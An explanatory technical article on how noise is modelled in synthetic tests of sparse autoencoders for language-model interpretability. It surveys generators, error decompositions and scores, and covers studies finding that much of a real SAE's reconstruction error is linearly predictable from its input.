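# Noise in synthetic tests of sparse autoencoders, and the structured error seen in language models

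## How is a sparse autoencoder tested on data with known features, and where does noise enter?

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers and updates that list at every layer. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, written x. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separately trained network that expresses an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train SAEs because the individual numbers in an activation rarely mean anything by themselves, while dictionary directions often match something a person can name, such as legal terminology or DNA sequences.

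Nobody knows which directions a language model really uses, so an SAE's dictionary can't be checked against them. Synthetic data avoid this problem. An experimenter chooses a set of directions, called true features, mixes them into artificial activations, trains an SAE on those activations, and compares the directions it learned with the true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses synthetic data because testing whether a score reflects an SAE's quality requires SAEs whose true quality can be computed. The experimenter also chooses what, if anything, to add to the mixed features, and this addition is the noise.

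### The autoencoder and the generator

Apart from the choice of letters, the SAE equations are those of Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*:

z = g(E(x − c) + a)

x̂ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed vector c from the input x, multiplies by a matrix E, adds a bias a and applies a function g that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of the result, z, belongs to one latent, a unit of the SAE with its own direction. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each latent's direction (a column of D) by its entry in z, sums these and adds c back. The output is the reconstruction x̂, and the SAE error is x − x̂.

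Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping few latents active. The oldest SAEs do this by setting negative entries to zero and adding a penalty on the sum of the entries of z. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries and needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE sets any entry below a learned threshold to zero.

A generator is the recipe for the artificial activations. In general form it reads

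x = Σ wᵢyᵢ + b + ε

Here yᵢ is the direction of true feature i, usually of length 1, and wᵢ is the feature's weight on this activation, which is usually zero. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a large synthetic test, uses 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once. To imitate some patterns in real data, it makes certain features tend to fire together and lets a "child" feature fire only when its "parent" does.

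Superposition means packing more features into a space than it has dimensions. Only 768 directions can be mutually perpendicular in 768 dimensions, but far more fit if they can overlap slightly. In SynthSAEBench, the average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour (identical directions have a cosine similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0). When two overlapping features are active together, each distorts the reading of the other. This interference is called superposition noise, but it comes from the sum Σ wᵢyᵢ itself and is present even when ε is zero.

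The term b is the same for every activation, and it can be large. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a b with a single non-zero entry, and varies that entry until the length of the mean activation is about 50 times the spread around the mean. Because b is constant, it adds no variance and so is not noise in the sense used here, but it can still disrupt training.

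The remaining term, ε, is everything in the activation that is neither a feature nor a constant. Published generators differ in what they use for it. A real language model computes its activations from the text deterministically, so a random ε in a generator represents whatever part of a real activation a sparse sum of directions leaves out.

In a small example with three dimensions, the four true features are y₁ = (1, 0, 0), y₂ = (0, 1, 0), y₃ = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and y₄ = (0.6, 0, −0.8). For one token, the first three are active with weights 3, 2 and 1, and y₄ is inactive. Their weighted sum is (3, 2.6, 0.8). With b = 0 and a noise sample of (0.1, −0.1, 0.2), the activation is x = (3.1, 2.5, 1.0).

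An SAE with only two latents, which point exactly along y₁ and y₂, now receives this activation. Its encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, subtracts 0.3 to suppress weak false firings, and sets negative results to zero. The latents are 2.8 and 2.2, so the reconstruction is (2.8, 2.2, 0) and the error is (0.3, 0.3, 1.0), with a squared length of 1.18. The second latent is 2.2 although the true weight is 2, because feature y₃ overlaps with y₂ and adds 0.6, while the noise subtracts 0.1 and the encoder's bias subtracts 0.3.

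### Three sources, one residual

Engels and colleagues split the SAE error into three parts:

SAE error = noise in the input + absent features + introduced error

The first part is ε. (They call it the dense component, and allow it to be Gaussian noise, nonlinear features or anything else that a few directions cannot capture.) The second is the sum of wᵢyᵢ over features for which the dictionary has no latent. The third is the sum of wᵢyᵢ − ŵᵢŷᵢ over the features it did learn, where ŵᵢ and ŷᵢ are the SAE's versions of the weight and the direction. Engels and colleagues print this last term with the opposite sign, a slip that does not affect their argument. In the example the three parts are

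(0.1, −0.1, 0.2) + (0, 0.6, 0.8) + (0.2, −0.2, 0) = (0.3, 0.3, 1.0)

The split accounts for the total error exactly, but it separates the causes less cleanly. Some of the introduced error arises because noise and absent features disturb the encoder. Whether a feature counts as absent or badly learned also depends on how close a match is required.

Features missing from the SAE are one source of noise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents for their 16,384 planted features, arguing that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has true features, whose number is unknown. At least three quarters of the planted features then have no latent of their own.

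An SAE can introduce error even when it has enough latents and the data is clean. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove this in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. They consider N features in M dimensions with at most K active, where K is at least 2 and M is smaller than N but large enough for the weights to be recoverable in principle. An SAE encoder is one linear map followed by a simple function applied to each entry. The linear map's output fills at most M dimensions, and no entry-by-entry function can turn that output into the correct N-dimensional code for every sparse combination. Some activations therefore get a worse code than the best one available, even without noise, and this shortfall is called the amortisation gap. The theorem shows that an encoder cannot be right for every possible sparse combination, but it does not establish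 how large the error will be on the combinations that actually occur.

On synthetic data the experimenter knows the true weights, the true directions and ε, and can compute each part of the error separately. On a language model only x and x̂ are available, and many combinations of causes can produce the same difference between them. For example, the earlier error of (0.3, 0.3, 1.0) could arise in three ways, all with the same activation and reconstruction. It could be pure noise, if the two features have weights 2.8 and 2.2 and the SAE recovered both exactly. It could be one absent feature, pointing along (0.3, 0.3, 1.0) with weight 1.09, and no noise. Or it could all be introduced error, if the activation consists of y₂ with weight 2.5 and a feature along (3.1, 0, 1.0) with weight 3.26. In that case the first latent is a tilted copy of that feature (cosine similarity 0.95), and both readings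 are too low.

Reconstruction error is easier to interpret across many activations than from a single one. A feature missing from the autoencoder adds error in the same direction each time it fires, while random noise adds error in varying directions. The relation between the error and the activation is also informative, and in real language models part of the error can be predicted from the activation.

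### The scores

Four scores recur in this literature, and they measure different things.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the average squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², divided by the total variance of the activations, which is their average squared distance from their mean. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the SAE does no better than always outputting the mean. Many papers report explained variance instead, which is 1 − FVU. FVU treats any noise in x as part of the activation, so an SAE that recovered every feature perfectly and ignored the noise would still have an FVU equal to the noise's share of the total variance.

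L0 is the average number of latents active per activation. On synthetic data, one can compare L0 with the true number of active features.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the dictionary contains the right directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute the absolute cosine similarity between every latent and every true feature, find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, and average over the pairs. O'Neill and colleagues define the score with Pearson correlation instead of cosine similarity. The one-to-one condition prevents two latents from being credited with the same feature. Suppose latent A has similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 with features 1 and 2, and latent B has 0.8 and 0.1. If each latent could be matched with its nearest feature, the average would be 0.85, though neither has learned feature 2. The best one-to-one pairing is A with 2 and B with 1, which gives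 an MCC of 0.55. Even random latents score above zero. With 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, a latent pointing in a random direction will have an absolute cosine similarity of roughly 0.15 with the nearest feature.

F1 measures how well each latent works as a yes-or-no detector for its best-matching true feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that are correct, recall is the share of the feature's firings that the latent detects, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a feature fires on 100 activations and its latent fires on 80, of which 60 are correct, then precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. The same noise can lower F1 and MCC by different amounts, because F1 depends heavily on the encoder's thresholds and MCC depends only on the decoder's directions.

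Even on data without noise, an SAE can explain most of the variance while recovering almost none of the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct L0. In the simplest version, where every feature was equally common, three of four SAE types reached an explained variance of about 0.67. One of the three, BatchTopK (which keeps the largest entries across a batch of activations instead of within each one), matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features from the same data. The other three left about a third of the variance unexplained, although the data contained no noise and each SAE had enough latents for every feature. Someone who saw only this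 residual could easily have mistaken it for noise in the activations.

### Kinds of noise

If ε is not zero, its covariance matrix gives how much it varies along each coordinate and how much the coordinates vary together. In two dimensions, the matrix is determined by two variances and one covariance. The examples below all have a total variance of 2, assuming that feature 1 in the last row is active half the time.

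| Kind of noise | Covariance in general | Variance of ε₁ | Variance of ε₂ | Covariance of ε₁ and ε₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | σ²I, the same in every direction | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coloured | Any fixed Σ that is not a multiple of I | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Low-rank | A fixed Σ that is zero in some directions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Signal-dependent | Σ(w), which changes with the feature weights | 1.9 if feature 1 is active, 0.1 if not | 1.9 if feature 1 is active, 0.1 if not | 0 |

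White noise is also independent of the signal. It does not have to be Gaussian. For example, noise is white if its coordinates are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

In the first three rows, each coordinate has the same distribution by itself, and the difference shows only along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). White noise has variance 1 along both. The coloured example has variance 1.8 along (1, 1) and 0.2 along (1, −1). The low-rank example, an extreme case of coloured noise, has variance 2 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1), so every draw lies on a single line.

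The noise in the last row is harder to detect because its covariance, averaged over all activations, is exactly that of the white example. The difference appears only when activations that contain feature 1 are compared with those that don't. Noise can also depend on the signal through its mean instead of its spread. For example, an extra component of size w₁w₂ along some direction appears only when features 1 and 2 are active together. Their weights determine this component completely, and it counts as noise only because a sum of fixed directions has no term for it.

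An SAE that recovered the signal perfectly would have the same average squared error, 2, in all four cases, and hence the same FVU for a given signal. Training is another matter, because squared error suits one kind of noise in particular. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, read the SAE loss as a statement about probabilities, an idea that goes back to Olshausen and Field's work on sparse coding in the 1990s. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, write out the proof. If ε is white and Gaussian with variance σ² in each direction, the probability density of x given a code z is proportional to exp(−‖x − Dz‖²/2σ²), leaving out the constant c. Let sparse codes be more probable beforehand, in proportion to exp(−λR(z)), where R is a sparsity penalty. The most probable code is then the one that minimises

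‖x − Dz‖² + 2σ²λR(z)

which is squared error plus a sparsity penalty. The proof holds the dictionary fixed, and an SAE's encoder only approximates the best code, but it does make clear what the loss assumes. It also ties the sparsity weight to the noise level: the stronger the noise, the more heavily the penalty should count. Mencattini and colleagues go on to replace the sparsity half of this model, which treats neighbouring patches of an image as unrelated, and keep the white noise.

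For coloured Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, the same derivation replaces ‖x − Dz‖² with (x − Dz)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − Dz), which divides the squared error in each direction by the noise variance there. In the coloured example, a residual of length 1 adds 0.56 to this loss along the noisy diagonal and 5 along the quiet one, whereas plain squared error adds 1 in both cases. An SAE trained on plain squared error can therefore lower its loss by using latents on the noisy diagonal, where much of the variation is noise. Missing a weak feature along the quiet diagonal raises its loss only slightly, even though the feature would be easiest to tell from noise there. A fixed loss is even less suited to signal-dependent noise, because the right weighting changes from one activation to the next.

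## What noise do synthetic generators contain?

Most of the synthetic generators that SAE researchers publish contain no noise. White noise would be a natural addition to synthetic activations because squared error suits it. Adding white noise is the convention in dictionary learning, an older field within signal processing from which SAE research took its equations.

A typical example is K-SVD, an algorithm for learning a dictionary from data that Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006. To test it, they drew 50 random directions in 20 dimensions, built each of 1,500 signals from three of them, and added white Gaussian noise. They set the amount of noise by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

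SNR = 10 log₁₀(average ‖signal‖² / average ‖ε‖²)

They ran the test at signal-to-noise ratios of 10, 20 and 30 decibels, and once without noise. At 10 decibels the noise has a tenth of the signal's energy, at 20 a hundredth, and at 30 a thousandth. If the signal averages to zero, the noise alone accounts for an FVU of about 0.09 at 10 decibels and 0.01 at 20.

### Generators built for sparse autoencoders

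SynthSAEBench adds no noise to its activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute each activation as a weighted sum of true features plus a fixed bias of length 0.5. The software behind the benchmark uses the same formula, and its guide, SAELens' *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, describes no option for noise. Users can supply their own function, but it changes the feature weights before the sum, so anyone who wants white noise in the activations has to add it separately.

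Other recent generators also add no noise. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, assume that an activation is exactly a fixed matrix times a sparse list of non-negative weights, and they built their Linear Representation Bench to satisfy that assumption. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, use a plain weighted sum of features in 16 settings that vary in the number of features and in how unevenly the features occur. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, mix a shared component into every feature direction to make the features overlap. They write that this lets them vary the overlap while "keeping sparsity and noise fixed", but their formula has no noise term. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in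 Sparse Autoencoders* adds only the constant offset described earlier.

The practice of leaving out noise goes back to the start of this line of work. In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company, showed that a simple SAE could recover planted features from toy data. The data had twice as many features as dimensions, and the main experiments used no noise. In an appendix, the researchers tried a denoising autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct clean data from a noisy input. They dropped this method because the noise level was an extra setting to tune and was more sensitive than the sparsity penalty.

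Conjecture also trained SAEs on a small language model, where dictionaries of different sizes agreed with each other much less than they had on the toy data. The researchers listed "irreducible background noise" among the possible reasons and suggested adding noise to the toy data to imitate it. One of them later suspected that the SAEs had not trained for long enough.

| Generator | Dimensions | True features | Noise term | Noise energy relative to signal |
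|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (K-SVD) | 20 | 50 | White Gaussian | 10%, 1%, 0.1% or 0 |
| Conjecture | 256 | 512 | None in the main experiments | 0 |
| Tang and colleagues | 768 | 1,000 | None | 0 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3,200 | None | 0 |
| *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* | 50 | 100 | None (constant offset only) | 0 |
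| Chaudhry and colleagues | 256 | 1,024 | None | 0 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (SynthSAEBench) | 768 | 16,384 | None | 0 |
| Choi and colleagues | 768 | 3,072 to 12,288 | None | 0 |

None of the seven SAE generators adds white noise, but they are not a complete survey. Some SAE work does use Gaussian noise, including the error simulations of Engels and colleagues.

The vocabulary probably helps the belief persist. SynthSAEBench uses Gaussian random numbers to choose the feature directions, which features fire together, and how strongly they fire. These all shape the signal, and the experimenter knows the outcome exactly. "Superposition noise" also comes from the signal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their generator as an extension of the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, in which a biased coin flip decides whether a feature is active and a Gaussian draw sets its weight. The "Gaussian" in that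 name refers to the weights, not to added error. Gribonval and Schnass, whose 2010 paper they cite for the model, analysed data that a dictionary fits exactly. Classical dictionary learning therefore has both noisy and noiseless traditions, and SAE benchmarks continue the noiseless one.

The theory behind SAEs also has no noise term. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) defines the linear representation hypothesis, which motivates SAEs, as x = Dz for a sparse z. The paper notes that this closely matches the model behind classical sparse coding, but Olshausen and Field's version of that model included Gaussian noise.

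Leaving noise out is reasonable for a lower-bound test, which is what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark. If an SAE fails when activations are exactly sums of features, noise can't be the cause, and the SAE is unlikely to work on a real model. But an SAE that passes may still do badly on noisy data, and the ranking of two SAE types could change when noise is added. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves warn of "phenomena in real networks that we have not thought to model".

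### Why white noise became the convention

In signal processing, noise usually comes from a device. A camera sensor, for example, adds a small random error to each pixel, and white noise, in which the errors are independent and have equal variance, is a reasonable first approximation. A language model has no sensor, so this reason for using white noise doesn't apply, but there are other reasons to consider it for an SAE benchmark.

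White noise is simple to specify because it needs only one number, σ, while a general covariance matrix in 768 dimensions needs 295,296. A single number is easy to report and vary, but it doesn't show how noise is spread across directions. In SynthSAEBench, activations have an average length of 28 with a standard deviation of 5, so their average squared length is about 809. White noise at an SNR of 10 decibels would have a total variance of 81, which is a standard deviation of only 0.32 in each of the 768 directions. Active features have typical weights of 4 to 5, and the features active on one token already produce interference with a standard deviation of about 1.03 along a random direction. The white noise would raise this to about 1.08. If noise with the same total variance, and therefore the same SNR, were confined to ten directions, its standard deviation in each would be 2.8, more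 than half the weight of a typical feature.

White Gaussian noise also has the same distribution after any rotation, so it favours no direction. This makes it a useful control. If an SAE recovers some features better than others when all are equally strong and equally common, the difference can't come from the noise favouring particular features. Real networks may not have this symmetry. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in some layers, mostly of protein and genomic models, a few directions hold most of the variance. That finding concerns whole activations and not just the unexplained part, but it gives little reason to assume that the unexplained part is spread evenly across directions.

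Preprocessing also breaks the symmetry. The same paper tests whitening, which rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction. If the original activations contained white noise, whitening would enlarge it most in the directions where the activations varied least. The noise therefore can't be white both before and after this step unless the activations already varied equally in every direction.

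Third, white noise makes proofs easier. *Sparse and Spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2015) proved that, under certain conditions, the dictionary-learning loss has a local minimum close to the true dictionary even when the data are noisy. The proof assumes white noise that is uncorrelated with the feature weights, but it allows some outliers, which are samples that do not follow the model.

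A simplified calculation shows how much whiteness helps. Suppose that k dictionary directions are active, none of them a combination of the others, and that the best-fitting combination of them is subtracted from the activation. Let P be the projection onto the space they span, s the signal, and Σ the covariance of the noise. If the noise has mean zero and is independent of the signal, the average squared length of what remains is

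‖(I − P)s‖² + trace((I − P)Σ)

For white noise in d dimensions, the second term is σ²(d − k), whichever k directions are active. The noise then raises the loss by a constant, so it doesn't favour one dictionary over another. For coloured noise, the second term is smaller when the active directions lie along directions where the noise is strong. In the coloured example given earlier, a latent on the noisy diagonal leaves a noise variance of 0.2 unexplained and a latent on the quiet diagonal leaves 1.8, whereas either latent would leave 1 with white noise.

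A theorem has to account for this pull towards noisy directions only if the noise is coloured. The calculation holds the active directions fixed, but an encoder selects them from the noisy input, so even white noise can have some influence. White noise is a fair assumption for a first proof but a poor one for a benchmark, because it removes the main way noise could mislead an SAE.

### A dense part beside the sparse part

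Other fields have models for data that are only partly sparse. One is robust principal component analysis, which Candès, Li, Ma and Wright set out in 2011. It splits a data matrix M into two:

M = L + S

L has low rank, meaning that every column is a combination of the same few directions, and S has few non-zero entries. If each column of M is a frame from a fixed security camera, L captures the background and S captures the people walking through. However, S is sparse in pixels rather than in a dictionary of features.

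Tasissa and colleagues removed that restriction in their work on dense and sparse coding. They gave each part its own dictionary. In the notation used for generators above, leaving out the constant b, their model is

x = Σ wᵢyᵢ + Av

The entries of v are mostly non-zero, so every activation varies along the columns of A. In a fit to natural images, the dense part captured smooth, low-frequency content and the sparse part captured finer detail.

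The two parts are hard to tell apart. One of Tasissa and colleagues' uniqueness results depends on the angle between the span of A and the span of the sparse dictionary. In superposition, the features normally span the entire space, so that angle is zero. A useful condition would have to involve only the few features active at one time.

The maker of synthetic data knows which part is dense and which is sparse, but an SAE has no separate place for the dense part and has to use latents to represent it. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives how an optimal dictionary represents a single variable when latents can't be negative and the sparsity penalty is small. The dictionary uses one latent if the variable is away from its minimum less than half the time, and two latents pointing in opposite directions if it is away more often. Sun and colleagues had already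 found such opposed pairs in SAEs trained on Gemma 2. If Dorrell's result applies to each dimension separately, a ten-dimensional dense part would take up 20 latents, none of which matches a planted sparse feature. The experimenter must then decide whether to score them as mistakes or as correct discoveries.

### Low-rank plus diagonal noise

Statisticians often describe correlated noise with a few shared factors plus some independent variation in each coordinate:

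ε = Fη + ξ, with covariance Σ = FFᵀ + diag(δ)

Here η is a short list of independent standard Gaussian numbers, F maps them into the activation space, and ξ is independent noise with variance δⱼ in coordinate j. With ten factors in 768 dimensions, the model has 8,448 parameters, far fewer than a general covariance matrix has. White noise is the special case where F is zero and every δⱼ is equal. An experimenter could move gradually from white to structured noise while keeping the total variance fixed, and see when the results change.

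SynthSAEBench already contains a matrix of this form, with 25 factors, but it controls which features fire together. Sampling from it takes little compute, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso can use it with 16,384 features. Sampling noise in 768 dimensions would take even less.

The main weakness is that the noise covariance is the same for every activation, whichever features are active. F and δ are also hard to choose, because estimating them from a language model requires first separating the noise from the features, which is the problem SAEs are supposed to solve. The line between noise and features is partly a matter of definition, since Fη is the previous model's dense part Av with Gaussian weights. If it is classed as noise, an SAE gets no credit for finding it.

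### Noise that depends on the signal

To let noise change with the active features, one can write

ε = m(w) + C(w)η

where η is white noise with variance 1 in each direction, and both the average m and the mixing matrix C depend on the feature weights w. Conjecture suggested a simple case in 2022. A feature might correspond to a spread of directions and not to a single one, and toy data could imitate this by jittering each feature's direction. If the jitter has size τ and is drawn afresh for each activation, then

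x = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ + τηᵢ), so ε = τ Σ wᵢηᵢ

For a given set of weights, this noise is white with variance τ²Σwᵢ² in each direction. The noise in an activation with four equally strong features therefore has twice the standard deviation of the noise in an activation with one feature of that strength. As in the earlier signal-dependent example, the covariance averaged over all activations looks white.

Preprocessing can produce a similar effect. Chaudhry and colleagues rescale every language-model activation to the same length before training an SAE. If the activations contained white noise of a fixed size, rescaling would shrink the noise on long activations and enlarge it on short ones.

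Signal-dependent noise is hard to test because, with enough freedom in m and C, the model can reproduce almost any measurement of real SAE error. A good match is then weak evidence that the model is right. The model needs an independent restriction, such as a single jitter size shared by all features.

### Residuals from a real sparse autoencoder

An experimenter can also avoid writing down a noise distribution at all. One trains an SAE on a language model, stores its errors, and adds a randomly chosen one to each synthetic activation:

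x = Σ wᵢyᵢ + eⱼ, where eⱼ = xⱼ − x̂ⱼ

Here xⱼ is a real activation and x̂ⱼ is its reconstruction. The result has the same covariance and extreme values as real SAE error. SynthSAEBench would be convenient for trying this, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the lengths of its activations to those in layer 10 of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Pythia-160m also has 768 dimensions, so errors from an SAE trained on that layer would fit with little adjustment.

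Random pairing, however, destroys any relation between an error and the activation it came from. Keeping each error with its own reconstruction doesn't solve this, because the two sum to the original activation, whose true features are unknown.

The errors also include features missed by the SAE that produced them, along with error that SAE introduced. Adding them to synthetic data as noise means that a new SAE that discovered one of the missed features would get no credit for it.

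Dorrell shows that the training objective itself influences what ends up in the error. In an ideal dictionary, a missing pattern can remain in the error only if it satisfies a condition with respect to every latent. Let c be the cosine similarity between the latent's direction and the pattern's, σ² the variance of the pattern's strength, and λ the weight of the sparsity penalty. While the latent is off, the pattern's strength, measured from its average, ranges from a lowest value s₋ to a highest value s₊. The condition is

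(λ/σ²)s₋ ≤ −c ≤ (λ/σ²)s₊

A pattern that varies widely while the latent is off easily meets the condition. But if the SAE has a "dog" latent, a "labrador" pattern never appears while that latent is off, so s₋ and s₊ are equal and only one exact value of c is allowed. At any other value, the dictionary can lower its loss by mixing some of the labrador direction into the "dog" latent's direction. Stored errors are therefore likely to under-represent specific features whose general category the SAE has learned.

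The condition applies to ideal dictionary learning, which has no encoder and penalizes the sum of the latents, so practical SAEs may depart from it. Dorrell tested an SAE trained on web text from GPT-2 small and found that the feature–error condition failed most clearly on computer code, where latents for formatting in ordinary text responded to whitespace. Errors collected on text unlike the SAE's training data would therefore include structure caused by the mismatch. Even on the same text, the allowed range for c widens as λ grows, so two SAEs trained on identical activations with different sparsity penalties can produce different noise.

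## How much of a real sparse autoencoder's error can be predicted from its input?

Engels and colleagues found that linear regressions on the activation x can predict about half of the SAE error x − x̂ and most of the variation in its size. They posted the work in October 2024 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2025. Storing real SAE errors and adding them to synthetic data breaks the link between each error and the activation it came from.

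They ran three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations, of which they used 150,000 for fitting and the other 97,000 for testing. Each model's activations have fewer than 5,000 dimensions, so there was little risk of the regressions overfitting. The 329 SAEs come from two public collections from 2024: Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU SAEs, and Llama Scope, which uses TopK SAEs that keep 50 latents active.

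The scores below are R² values, the share of a quantity's variance that a regression predicts on the held-out activations. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the regression does no better than always guessing the average.

### The size of the error

The error norm test finds the direction a for which a·x, plus a constant, best approximates the squared length of the error, ‖x − x̂‖². In Engels and colleagues' layer-by-layer results, R² is low in the first few layers, climbs quickly to between 0.8 and 0.95, and drops steeply in the last few. They give a range of 0.70 to 0.95 for every combination of model, layer, width and L0, but that range fits only the middle layers.

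Four simpler predictors of the error's size were tested to see whether something simple explains the score, such as long activations having large errors. The predictors were the activation's length, the token's identity, the number of active latents and the language model's loss on that token. For Gemma 2 9B SAEs with about 131,000 latents, each did much worse than the full activation in most layers. In the first few layers, however, token identity did better than the full activation.

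A linear function can sometimes predict a squared length exactly. Suppose the error consists of two perpendicular features that the SAE has missed, with weights of 3 and 2 whenever they are active. If both are active, the squared length is 9 + 4 = 13. If only the first is active, it is 9. A linear probe that points along 3 times the first direction plus 2 times the second also gives 13 and 9 in these two cases.

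When the weights vary, the prediction is no longer exact, but it can still be good. Engels and colleagues consider weights drawn from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. Their formula gives a correlation of 6/√44, or 0.90, between the probe and the squared length, although they print 0.73 because of a slip in the last step. Missing features of this kind should therefore give an R² of about 0.82, close to what Engels and colleagues measured on real errors.

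They also applied the test to the activations themselves, and x predicted its own squared length almost perfectly. They take this as support for the idea that activations are sums of many one-dimensional features. The support is weak, because a high score shows only that a vector's size depends on which directions are present in x. Noise that grows when certain features are active would also score high, though white noise would not, because its size cannot be predicted from x.

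Wider and sparser SAEs had less predictable error sizes. If missing features make error size predictable, that would explain the effect of width, since a wider SAE misses fewer features.

A third regression predicts the error of a large SAE from that of a small one. It scales the small SAE's error by a single constant c, so it can succeed only if both SAEs have large errors on the same tokens. For pairs of Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with L0 near 60, R² was high for every pair and fell gradually as the difference in size grew. Making an SAE wider therefore reduces its errors without much changing which tokens it reconstructs worst.

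SAEs also seem to have more trouble with unfamiliar text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B using an SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on chat transcripts. Inputs unlike the usual distribution needed more latents and often had a larger reconstruction error.

### The error vector

Predicting the size of an error is much easier than predicting the error itself, which has thousands of coordinates. In the error vector test, Engels and colleagues fit a matrix B so that Bx plus a constant is as close as possible to the error, x − x̂. The average R² over the coordinates ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, depending on the SAE.

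A missing feature produces error that can be predicted linearly from the input. Suppose every activation x is a combination of the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has a latent for only the first. The error is then the second coordinate of x, and the matrix that keeps that coordinate and discards the first predicts the error perfectly. Engels and colleagues conclude that there are large linear subspaces that SAEs mostly fail to learn.

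R² fell as SAEs became wider, which fits this reading. It also fell as L0 rose, whereas in the norm test SAEs with more active latents had more predictable errors. The two tests are evidently sensitive to different things, so a generator that reproduces one score may not reproduce the other.

The linear error is Bx, the part of the error that the regression predicts, and the nonlinear error is the rest. This split does not identify what causes either part. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear error comes mostly from absent features and the dense component of their model, and the nonlinear error mostly from error introduced by the SAE. They support this with simulations that add Gaussian noise, but there are reasons to expect each part to contain a mixture of these sources.

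Features missing from the autoencoder's dictionary can end up in the nonlinear error. A linear map from Gemma 2 9B's 3,584-dimensional activations can isolate at most 3,584 independent features, and superposition implies that there are many more. When several missing features share the same dimensions, no single matrix can recover all of their weights.

Introduced error can also end up in the linear part. Suppose that a feature is inactive half the time and otherwise has a weight of 1 or 3, equally often. The SAE has the right direction for the feature but underestimates its weight by 0.3 whenever it is active. The error is then 0 or 0.3, and a straight line fitted to the error as a function of the weight predicts two thirds of the error's variance. Most of the error therefore counts as linear, even though the dictionary isn't missing any features. Engels and colleagues assume that introduced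 error has no linearly predictable part, and they note that if it does have one, their method attributes too little error to the SAE and too much to the dense component.

### How much error is left after the linear part

To see how the two parts change with the size of the SAE, Engels and colleagues define a nonlinear FVU. Leaving out the constant, it is

nonlinear FVU = average ‖x − x̂ − Bx‖² / total variance of x

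An SAE's nonlinear FVU equals FVU × (1 − R²), where R² is the fraction of the error's variance, pooled over all coordinates, that is linearly predictable from the input. For example, if an SAE has an FVU of 0.25 and half of its error is linearly predictable, its nonlinear FVU is 0.125. The published R² values weight every coordinate equally, so the formula is only approximate for them.

In middle layers, nonlinear FVU stayed about the same as SAEs grew wider at a fixed L0. For Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, with L0 near 60, Engels and colleagues fitted the total FVU of an SAE with W latents by the curve 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317), and the nonlinear FVU by a constant of 0.122. The two fits give these values:

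| Latents | Total FVU | Linear error | Nonlinear error | Linear share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 61% |
| 131,072 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 51% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 44% |

Increasing the number of latents 64-fold removed about half of the linear error and none of the nonlinear error. In a sample of 100 individual tokens, the linear error also shrank as latents were added, while the nonlinear error on each token mostly stayed the same size. Using a small SAE's nonlinear error to help predict a larger SAE's total error reduced the unexplained variance by up to 5%.

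The constant of 0.122 is not a general property of language models. It holds at one level of sparsity, because nonlinear FVU fell when L0 rose. In four other layers (5 and 19 of the 2B model, 9 and 31 of the 9B model), nonlinear FVU also fell somewhat as width increased, although Gemma Scope has too few SAEs at those layers to be sure. That it stayed flat across widths at two middle layers is modest evidence for a kind of error that width can't reduce.

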